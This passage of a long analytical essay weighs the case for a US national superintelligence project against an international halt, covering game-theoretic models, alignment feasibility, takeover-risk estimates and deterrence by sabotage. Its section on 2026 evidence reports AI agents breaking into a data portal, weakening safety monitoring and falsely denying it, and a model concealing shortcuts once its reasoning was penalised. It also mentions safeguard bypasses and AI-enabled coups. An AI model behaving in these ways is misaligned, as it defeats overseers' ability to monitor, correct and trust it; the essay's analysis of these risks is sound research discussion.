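With the starting values, an agreement that holds is better than the project whenever m is above about 1%. Someone could therefore think a treaty would be far better than a race and still support the project because they don't believe they can get one.

The camps often address different questions here. When Aschenbrenner calls a treaty "fanciful" in *The Free World Must Prevail*, he is making a claim about q, while Scher and colleagues are comparing T with P when they call preventing superintelligence the only acceptable solution. Polls also mostly measure desirability. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but that is little evidence of whether Beijing would comply with a ban.

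In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither race. In a stag hunt, each side would rather stop as long as it is sure that the other will. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, argues that AI is a stag hunt for anyone who takes extinction seriously. A 10% chance of losing control is enough to make AI a stag hunt if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

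The post replies to Hunter Ash, an opponent of AI restrictions, who claimed that the chance of doom would have to be "well north of 50%". That would be right only if doom were no worse than victory is good. One commenter notes that an ageing leader might come close to that view if superintelligence could let them live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

I think the post is right about incentives, but it doesn't fully answer Ash, who was worried about a rival that builds in secret. The post shows when a government would keep its promise if it knew its partner was doing the same, and it says verification and assurance are the hard part.

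A model by Roussel and colleagues shows how much a country's willingness to pause can depend on whether its rival pauses too. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, a mutual pause is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. But a country would pause while its rival raced only if that ratio were about nine. Between those two ratios, both governments would keep a treaty if they trusted it and race if they didn't.

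Published odds can also mislead. Plan A puts the chance of its proposal happening at 5–20%, as Rodriguez and Cox report, but that figure includes futures in which no president tries. A president deciding whether to try needs the chance of success given a serious attempt, which should be higher.

### What the model leaves out

The inputs aren't independent. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and that such fast growth would also make it hard to control. So someone who moves from a relaxed view of the race to an alarmed one should probably raise m as well as lower v. Going from v = 0.6 and m = 10% to v = 0 and m = 50% cuts the required q from 83% to 25%.

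Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a lead on safety has the opposite effect, because it should make m lower for a well-run project than for the close race that follows a failed treaty. If m is 30% for the project but 50% after a failed treaty, the required q rises from 37% to 53%.

The model also leaves out war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. If any race carries a 20% chance of a war that destroys everything of value, the required q at m = 10% falls from 71% to 40%. Enforcing a halt could start a war too, which would lower T.

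T depends heavily on what people do during the halt, so critics who ask how it would end are asking about one of the most important numbers in the calculation. If m is 50% and the halt eventually ends in the same race with the same risk, T is only 0.43, not counting the value of the extra years, and no chance of success is high enough to justify giving up the lead. If researchers used the halt to bring m down to 10% before the race resumed, T would be 0.77 and the required q would be 23%.

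Governments also have more than two options. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make itself resilient enough to avoid disaster whether or not it wins the race, instead of concentrating on winning or restricting the pace of AI. This could raise v by making a rival's lead less dangerous, but it would affect m much less.

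### Pursuing both courses

A country could negotiate while it races. In the model, a failed agreement does harm only because the United States slows down during the attempt. If it didn't slow down, w′ would equal w, and any chance of a treaty would be worth pursuing.

Racing, or even talk of a race, may reduce the chance of an agreement, as *Against Aschenbrenner* warns. Suppose slowing down first would give a 30% chance. At m = 50%, negotiating while racing is still the better choice if the chance stays above about 13%, but at m = 90% it has to stay above 28%. A moderate can therefore treat talks as an easy addition to a national project, while someone with MIRI's views has good reason to see the project as a threat to the talks.

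Supporters of a project also hope that a big lead would push China into a deal. The formulas from Roussel and colleagues suggest that a lead alone could make a deal less likely, because the follower has little reason to join a pause that mostly preserves the leader's victory. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both sides pause, the follower joins only if losing control is at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. For equal rivals, the threshold is 1.6 times. But if the loser still gets 70% of the value of winning, instead of nothing, the follower's threshold drops to about 0.4 times. Using a project as leverage therefore depends on Aschenbrenner's plan to share the benefits, and on Beijing believing the offer.

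## Can alignment be solved during a race?

Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, and Yudkowsky and Soares all expect today's alignment methods to fail somewhere between current models and systems far smarter than any person. They disagree about how long finding better methods would take and whether people would survive the mistakes made along the way.

### How hard is the problem?

Developers steer current models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. In the chapter "IIIc. Superalignment" of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that this method will break down once people can no longer judge the outputs. If a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, no rater can tell whether the code contains a hidden way in for attackers, so the ratings can't reliably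 guide training.

He expects developers to overcome this in two stages. First, they would align systems somewhat smarter than people by combining several partial methods. People can often judge work they couldn't have produced, and AI assistants can point out suspicious parts. A model that learns to be honest on problems people can check may also stay honest on problems they can't. Aschenbrenner and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this by having a small model supervise a larger one, and good behaviour partly carried over. Developers could also look for signs of lying inside a model, or read the reasoning that many models write before answering.

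In the second stage, millions of these systems would work out how to align their far more capable successors. They would work on computers cut off from the internet, with other AI systems monitoring them. Aschenbrenner doesn't think such defences would contain a true superintelligence, but they would give researchers more room for error.

He thinks the first stage will probably work. The second stage frightens him because the jump from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI might take less than a year. The resulting systems might be designed quite differently and no longer reason in English, and the first serious failures might already be catastrophic. He therefore wants a lead long enough to pause for months at the critical point.

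Kokotajlo also relies on AI researchers, but he told Rodriguez and Cox that three months would not be nearly enough. A misaligned AI that understood its situation could hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so developers couldn't simply test for the problem and fix it. He expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. Four restarts of three months each would take a year, twice the American lead that MIRI estimated in 2025. Safety measures may also slow training or use extra compute. Kokotajlo thinks people would probably solve alignment if governments carried out Plan A really well, but he expects people to fail as things stand.

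Yudkowsky and Soares don't think present methods would work even with a years-long lead. They argue in their book that researchers can experiment and fail as often as they like until an AI system could kill everyone, but that their method has to work on the first system that could. They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but they can't reach it for repairs after launch, and they have lost probes to errors that looked trivial afterwards. Engineers also understand probes far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model. MIRI therefore treats human extinction as the default outcome unless governments halt development.

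### What developers can learn from failure

Aschenbrenner's plan works only if failures show themselves while they are still cheap, and if lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones.

Researchers at Anthropic have described how an iterative strategy might work. They would audit a model at several points in its training, using many methods at once. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. They would stop when they had a model that appeared well aligned, or when they had failed so consistently that they needed a different plan.

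The strategy depends heavily on how good the audits are. Suppose half of all attempts produce a misaligned model and the audits never reject a good one. If the audits catch 80% of the misaligned models, the first model to pass has a 17% chance of being misaligned. If they catch only 20%, the chance is 44%, and allowing more attempts doesn't lower it. More attempts could even raise it if the developers' fixes remove the signs the audits look for but leave the cause in place.

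The second condition is harder to check in advance. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI might become less aligned as it approaches superintelligence, because more capable systems act more independently, can scheme more coherently, have more options that their training never covered, and may generalise from that training in stranger ways. If alignment worsens gradually, researchers can use each generation to practise for the next. But a model might behave well mainly because it can't gain by misbehaving, and its record would then be poor evidence of how a successor that could gain would behave.

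AIs could do far more alignment research than people can, but someone still has to judge it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks "we have a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, and is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Researchers could then use a great deal of that work to help automate the rest, which Carlsmith calls conceptual research. Predicting how a superintelligence would act in a situation nobody can safely create seems to belong in this harder category.

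*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* already provides some evidence for the easier category. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the problems they targeted, and the models largely kept their general abilities. But public benchmarks could already measure all ten problems, whereas Kokotajlo worries most about failures that no benchmark detects.

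A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. Developers can ultimately judge progress in capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, and they can try again after a failure. Alignment rests on human judgment, which may be wrong, and a bad enough failure can't be undone. In a race, companies would automate both at once, and alignment would fall further behind.

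Aschenbrenner shares some of this worry. He wrote in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that using weaker AI to align stronger AI "really shouldn't be our only plan". He expected it to leave developers unsure whether a system was safe, so that they would either gamble on it or hold back a safe one they needed to beat China.

### Bensinger's reply to Aschenbrenner

In *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, Rob Bensinger (2024) of MIRI agreed with much of Aschenbrenner's essay. He accepted that superintelligence was more likely 5 or 15 years away than 50, that mishandling it could kill everyone, and that AI companies were not serious enough about security. But he thought controllable superintelligence was far more speculative than superintelligence itself. He wanted the United States to lead an alliance to prohibit AI smarter than people. Governments that weren't yet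 convinced could start by confining frontier development to a few monitored computing clusters, with no exceptions for any government, so that they could shut it down later.

Bensinger wants some alignment research to continue and thinks it could succeed, but he objects that Aschenbrenner's plan gives up on every future in which it fails. The plan needs several unknown scientific breakthroughs within a few years, in a field that has moved slowly, and it needs a large bureaucracy to recognise and apply them correctly. Bensinger compares this to opening a thirty-digit combination lock. A ban is much easier for governments, because they ban things all the time and don't have to get the details exactly right. If they overreact, people lose some useful AI but survive.

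The comparison makes a halt look easier than it is. After agreeing to a ban, governments would have to keep choosing to enforce it for decades while algorithms improve and chips spread. One commenter replied to Bensinger that even a small loss of international will could quickly turn a halt into a catastrophe. The commenter thought the two sides disagreed mainly because they started with different estimates of the risk, about 5% for Aschenbrenner and 90% for MIRI, and doubted that argument would bring them much closer.

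Another comment in the same discussion describes the national project as psychologically odd, because officials would have to understand the danger well enough to handle superintelligence with extreme care and still decide to build it. This is odd only if understanding the danger means rating it as highly as MIRI does.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, put numbers on the middle ground in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He estimated the risk that AI systems take over for different levels of political will:

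| How much will there is | Time gained for safety | Chance of this situation | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong international agreement | About 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| US government makes a longer American lead a top security priority | 1–3 years | 10% | 13% |
| Leading company spends much of its lead on safety | 2–9 months at most | 25% | 20% |
| Leading company mostly doesn't, but a few dozen staff at most take the problem seriously | Very little | 45% | 45% |
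| Almost no will at all | None | 15% | 75% |

Together these give an overall risk of about 38%, and the last two rows account for about four fifths of it. The risk is 25 percentage points lower in the third row, where the leading company is willing to use up a lead of a few months, than in the fourth. It is only another 13 points lower under a ten-year agreement.

Supporters of a national project could find this encouraging, since the second row is fairly close to what Aschenbrenner wants and nearly as safe as a treaty. But a project whose leaders cared only about winning would fall in the fourth row. In the previous section's model, moving from 13% to 45% lowers the chance of success a treaty needs from 64% to 23%.

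The estimates are one researcher's judgment, and the rows differ in more than time. A company willing to stop for six months is probably more careful in other ways, so six months alone might reduce the risk much less than the table suggests. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic and puts the risk of total catastrophe at 15% even under his team's own Plan A. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reject the low figures in the first three rows, which depend on researchers usually succeeding when they make a serious effort.

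### The evidence from 2026

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*. In June, an agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A few days after the *Fortune* report, ABC News described two newer cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might only have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation.

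Aschenbrenner can point out that these failures were discovered, did limited harm and gave researchers something to study, which is what an iterative plan needs. OpenAI couldn't explain the latest ones, though, which is less encouraging. Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect visible failures at this stage, from models that aren't yet capable enough to hide their aims or to win a conflict with people. Because both sides expect incidents like these in 2026, the incidents do little to settle which side is right. Researchers would learn more from a fall in their number, provided they could show that the models hadn't just become better at concealment.

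Google published an example of that problem in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During a training run, it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, which could have passed for an improvement, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google caught the problem and uses it to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. The case supports Aschenbrenner's 2024 recommendation that developers avoid training models against their own monitoring. It also shows how easily a company could break that rule by accident, especially if it were in a hurry.

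Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the most careful public argument that current models are safe. It raised the company's rating of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It argues, in part, that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. It lists as one limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, experience with earlier models would be a much poorer guide.

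Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

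This seems to be the most important evidence of the year. If models are safe mostly because they can't yet do enough damage, they will become less safe as they become more capable, unless alignment methods improve too. Capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, so researchers may not have long to develop better methods. The finding is evidence against the view that the good record so far proves current methods work. It doesn't show that better methods are out of reach, so Aschenbrenner could accept it and ask for more alignment research.

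People inside Anthropic and OpenAI disagree along similar lines. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates there. Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and sources said these models were becoming harder to monitor. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One researcher expected models smarter than people to be able to "trick us successfully", at which point many existing safety methods would stop working.

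The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But these sources have seen models that outsiders haven't, and they still don't agree on whether the problem is solvable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic looks very good to someone who believes its methods can solve the problem, because the remaining work is mostly careful execution. If the difficulties go well beyond those methods, no amount of care by one company is enough.

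### Would a leader spend its lead?

Six months of safety work might make a large difference, but the leading developer would have to choose to do it. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In Situational Awareness, he imagines leaders who see ambiguous alignment results and consider delaying the next training run by three months. Then they learn that China has stolen their model and started its own intelligence explosion.

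By late 2026 companies had accepted some delays. OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development, and it told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. These are real sacrifices, but much smaller than stopping for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

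A company could also hold back a release without giving up any of its lead. Some employees want to keep future frontier models inside the companies. That would reduce revenue, but the companies could still use those models to build the next ones, so research might not slow at all. Fewer outsiders would see what the models could do. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

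A leader also has to recognise the critical point when it arrives. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a November securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. If METR's suspicion is right, the company took about four months to reach that view. Such a delay would be too long for a developer with a six-month lead. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report, so a company can change the rule that is supposed to stop it.

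Even a well-informed leader in the race may have little incentive to pause. Suppose a pause would cut the leader's risk of losing control by a third but lower its chance of winning from 80% to 70%. Suppose also that the rival wouldn't pause, and that the leader values a rival's safe victory at 30% of its own. The pause is then worthwhile only if the leader puts the original risk above about 23%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a problem for a national project. The people with the most reason to start one, who think the risk of losing control is around 5% or 10%, also have the least reason to stop it partway through.

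Leaders could change their minds if they saw alarming evidence, and Aschenbrenner's plan relies on them doing so. But hidden failures would give them no such evidence, and ambiguous results are easy to explain away when a rival is close. Several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, and some feared that the executives would put profit ahead of safety. A government project would have less need for profit, but officials who had spent billions to beat China would be similarly tempted to put winning ahead of safety.

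Leaders could reduce the temptation by giving someone else the power to stop them before the race gets that close, as Harris and Harris propose for major training runs. A steady limit, such as Kokotajlo's cap on research compute or the slower pace Amodei wants, would spread the pause over a longer period instead of saving it for a crisis. These arrangements could make an American developer more likely to stop, but they would not lengthen its lead over a foreign rival that kept going.

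## Would the first to superintelligence gain lasting control?

Racing is worth its risks only if the winner gains something that a runner-up can't soon match. Aschenbrenner thinks the winner would gain a decisive advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. Some critics doubt this, while others accept it and argue that it makes racing too dangerous.

### The steps to a decisive advantage

The argument in Situational Awareness has five steps:

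1. AI systems take over AI research, and one country reaches superintelligence first.
2. That country makes decades of military progress in a few years.
3. Robot factories build the new weapons in huge numbers, including thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.
4. A rival's nuclear forces can no longer deter an attack.
5. The leader uses its advantage before anyone catches up.

Superintelligence would have to change the balance of power about as suddenly as the atomic bomb did to give its first developer lasting control. Katzke and Futerman point out that if military gains came gradually, rivals could keep up through their own projects, or see defeat coming and attack first.

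The claims about production and nuclear deterrence are the most contested. The political scientist James Fearon challenges both in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An AI system might have a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but armed forces would still need factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. Robots and AI managers could remove some of the resulting delays, but probably not the time needed to build and test hardware.

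An attacker can cancel a nuclear deterrent only with a first strike that destroys every weapon or a defence that stops every weapon that survives. Fearon expects an attacker to achieve neither. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities, or hide missile submarines in a lake, where no enemy navy can follow.

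Aschenbrenner's best answer is to combine a first strike with interceptors. Suppose the defender has 100 warheads and the strike has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, at least one warhead survives 63% of the time. If interceptors then have a 99% chance of stopping each survivor, the chance that any warhead lands falls to about 1%. But the failures probably wouldn't be independent, since one unnoticed error could spoil the whole attack, and no leader could check the 99% figures beforehand.

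Fearon's countermeasures also take time. A country that had spent years dispersing its weapons would be much better placed than one that started only when its rival's intelligence explosion began. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might shut down an enemy's military by hacking alone, before any factory had built anything. Fearon replies that such damage would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

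Even if Fearon is right, the winner could gain a great deal. Nuclear weapons protect a country from invasion much better than they protect its influence or its economy. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. China could end up similarly safe but far behind the United States, which would be bad for Beijing but wouldn't give America lasting control.

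### How large is the American lead?

The easiest public comparison uses open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the best of them are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model with the first publicly available proprietary model to reach the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

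Other measurements give a larger gap. The research group Epoch AI compared hacking abilities in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) and found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested two older Chinese models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and put them four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

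The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

A lead of three to ten months looks small beside the technological gap of 20 to 30 years between the two sides in the Gulf War. For a three-month lead to produce a gap that large, military technology would have to advance 80 to 120 times faster than usual, or 40 to 60 times faster with a six-month lead. Aschenbrenner's century of progress in less than a decade is a little over ten times faster. On these figures, the American lead would be decisive only if the intelligence explosion were far faster than that, or if hacking were enough to disarm a rival.

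But the gap between models is a poor measure of one country's lead over another. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese companies may too. Release policy also distorts the comparison. Judged by open-weight models alone, the United States would appear to trail China, because the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost three months further back than Kimi.

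Chips may matter more than models, because a country with more chips can run more copies of an AI that does research. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If both countries had the same model, the United States could run roughly seven times as many copies. This advantage depends partly on export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. China is stronger in human talent. It produces far more top AI researchers than the United States, according to an analysis cited by TIME, although many of them work in America.

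Theft could close the gap in models overnight, but not the gap in chips. Chinese companies may also be catching up through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A Chinese commentary, 佘 (2026), *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes accusations of this from American agencies and companies, and Moonshot's reply that its gains came from an original design. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro improved even though American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, which suggests that Moonshot can make progress without much copying. It doesn't show how earlier models were made.

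Abilities spread quickly between AI developers. Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was strong at the same task. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of the paper's simulated tests. Anthropic published the paper and competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

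A country whose rivals are only months behind can gain lasting control only if it uses its lead to stop them. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and never attacked the Soviet bomb programme. A president with a few months' lead in superintelligence would have to be much more aggressive, or almost immediately persuade China to accept Aschenbrenner's offer of shared benefits.

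### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman start from two premises in the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They argue that a country acting on these premises would face three dangers and would have to survive all of them to win.

**War.** A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong reason to stop the project first. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles and hope that the conflict stays limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this:

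- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The United States might hide how close it is. But its data centres, electricity use and supply chains would be hard to conceal.
- China might expect to win. But that requires a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

If Chinese spies can steal the American model, the national project helps China keep up. Better security could prevent that, but it may leave China with force as the only way to stop the project. Concentrating the work at a few secure sites also makes it easier to destroy.

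**Loss of control.** Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control of a superintelligence would be worse if the system gave its builder a decisive military advantage, because a system that could defeat every army could also defeat the country that built it. They also argue that the very fast progress that would produce a decisive lead would make loss of control more likely, though they don't estimate how likely.

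A national project meant to save democracy might end it at home, because whoever controlled a system that could overpower China could also use it to overpower Congress and the courts.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt) and illustrate it with a table of payoffs. If the payoffs are read in the order that fits their description, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. Even quite unreliable inspections could therefore be good enough.

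### How a supporter of the project could reply

The trap argument is strongest against someone who is certain of both premises. A supporter of a national project might think superintelligence has only a 30% chance of being decisive and want to build it as insurance. China's leaders could accept the same estimate and still decide that it didn't justify attacking a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman mostly treat awareness of the stakes as something a government either has or lacks, but a government could easily be worried enough to compete without being worried enough to start a war.

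China may not be that worried. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted to use AI as a tool. If so, an attack on American data centres seems unlikely for now, but the United States also has much less reason to hurry. Supporters of a national project would then have to argue that American companies will build superintelligence anyway, and that the United States should be well ahead when the Chinese government changes its mind.

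A supporter of a national project can accept that a fast intelligence explosion raises the risk of losing control and still put the total risk at only 5% or 10%. The premises of the trap argument imply that the risk is higher, but not how much higher.

The payoffs are also open to challenge. A government that valued an uncontested victory at 12 instead of 2 would do better by racing even if it knew its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman rule this out by assuming that states seek safety rather than dominance, and that winning is very dangerous. The first assumption fits the usual American argument for racing, which is to prevent a Chinese victory. Whether the second holds depends on how well the project could control its AI and the people in charge of it.

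The trap argument doesn't refute the case for a national project, but it makes the most dramatic version hard to defend. The more decisive someone expects superintelligence to be, the more seriously they have to take the risks of an attack, a loss of control and a coup. Someone who expects it to be less powerful has less reason to fear these dangers, but also less reason to expect a large gain from building it first.

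### Could a national project threaten democracy?

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who can refuse to fire and officials who can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems did most of the work of these soldiers and officials, a president or project director would need far fewer willing people. Fearon cites a 2025 report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, *AI-Enabled Coups*, which describes AI workforces loyal to a single leader and systems with hidden loyalties that would be hard for others to detect.

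A national project would add to this danger in some ways. Secrecy would let fewer people spot an abuse, and haste would leave less time for public debate. If the government merged the leading laboratories, no independent American company would have comparable AI to expose or resist an abuse.

Aschenbrenner argues that the law restrains a government better than it would restrain a chief executive with superintelligence. This is a good reason to prefer a national project to a single dominant company. It is less convincing when several companies are close together, as they were in late 2026, because each can check the others to some extent. Existing laws also rely on people to enforce them, and superintelligence could make those people much easier to ignore.

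As a further safeguard, Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence should follow constitutional principles even when its operators tell it not to, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Developers would first have to solve alignment well enough to make this reliable. Someone would also have to decide what the AI should do when lawyers disagree about what the constitution requires. Both tasks need time and outside scrutiny, which would be scarce in a secret race.

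Fearon argues that if superintelligence had godlike powers, it would make little sense to race for it, because no system of accountability could be strong enough for people to trust even their own leaders with it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the same risk of attack could be stabilizing, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If every government expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for AI dominance, none should make one. The AI Safety Newsletter explains that rivals would have a motive for sabotage because a government that controlled a superintelligence could threaten them, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone.

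Under this plan, governments would spy on each other's AI projects and make clear what they wouldn't tolerate, chiefly handing AI research entirely to AI systems. They would respond to violations with increasingly severe measures, from cyberattacks to missile strikes. Building data centres far from cities would reduce the number of people such a strike might kill. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas this plan relies on sabotage to stop a dangerous project before it finishes, so it wouldn't matter much whether anyone could prove who carried out the sabotage.

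The plan conflicts with a heavily defended national project. Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centres to remain vulnerable and advise against protecting them in ways that would look like a major escalation, whereas Harris and Harris want new sites built to resist saboteurs.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold raises the most serious objection, that governments might not know when to act. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. Spies also have many laboratories to watch, and a breakthrough could come faster than they can report it. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence. Each side might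 also strike early for fear that the other is about to.

Most alarms about a rival's dash for superintelligence could be false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a 5% chance of making a real dash in a given year. Spies detect a real dash 80% of the time, but they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about 30% of their alarms would then be real. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a project that posed no immediate threat.

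Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem. States would spy, misjudge and consider attacks anyway, and the danger would be greater without agreed limits and a series of milder responses. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They also think the limits can be vague. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has used one to take down its power grid.

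Their first point is fair, and it makes the plan look better than an unregulated race. The comparison with the power grid is weaker, because a blackout is obvious to everyone and automated research inside a data centre isn't. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would normally know much less. If AI takes over research gradually, there may never be a clear moment to act.

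Abecassis, of MIRI's team, doubts that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined government, because stopping voluntarily would also end its project, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the racer would also have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would justify harsher measures. They think the plan could be useful even if it only slowed the racer or pushed it towards safer methods. They hope deterrence would eventually lead both sides to accept inspections.

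If Fearon is right, countries with a secure nuclear deterrent would have much less reason to sabotage a rival's project, since they could safely let the rival reach superintelligence first. But Karl Mueller of RAND warns in the same collection that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

### Which outcome is worst?

Loss of control over AI, rule by a rival state and rule by a small group at home would all be terrible, but the camps differ in how much they worry about each.

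MIRI ranks loss of control far above the other risks because it expects loss of control to kill everyone. In a 2023 article quoted by Katzke and Futerman, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should fear a violated moratorium more than "a shooting conflict between nations". MIRI expects anyone who builds a superintelligence to lose control of it, so it also sees little chance that China or anyone else would rule through one.

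Aschenbrenner takes extinction seriously too, but he thinks a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end. Robot police would obey every order, and near-perfect lie detectors would expose dissent, so no coup or uprising could succeed. Someone who expects such a regime to last forever may consider it almost as bad as extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view about the first atomic test, saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

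Katzke and Futerman accept that extinction is worse for humanity than conquest, though a government might consider them equally bad. They also give much more weight than Aschenbrenner does to the possibility that a group of Americans ends democracy in the United States.

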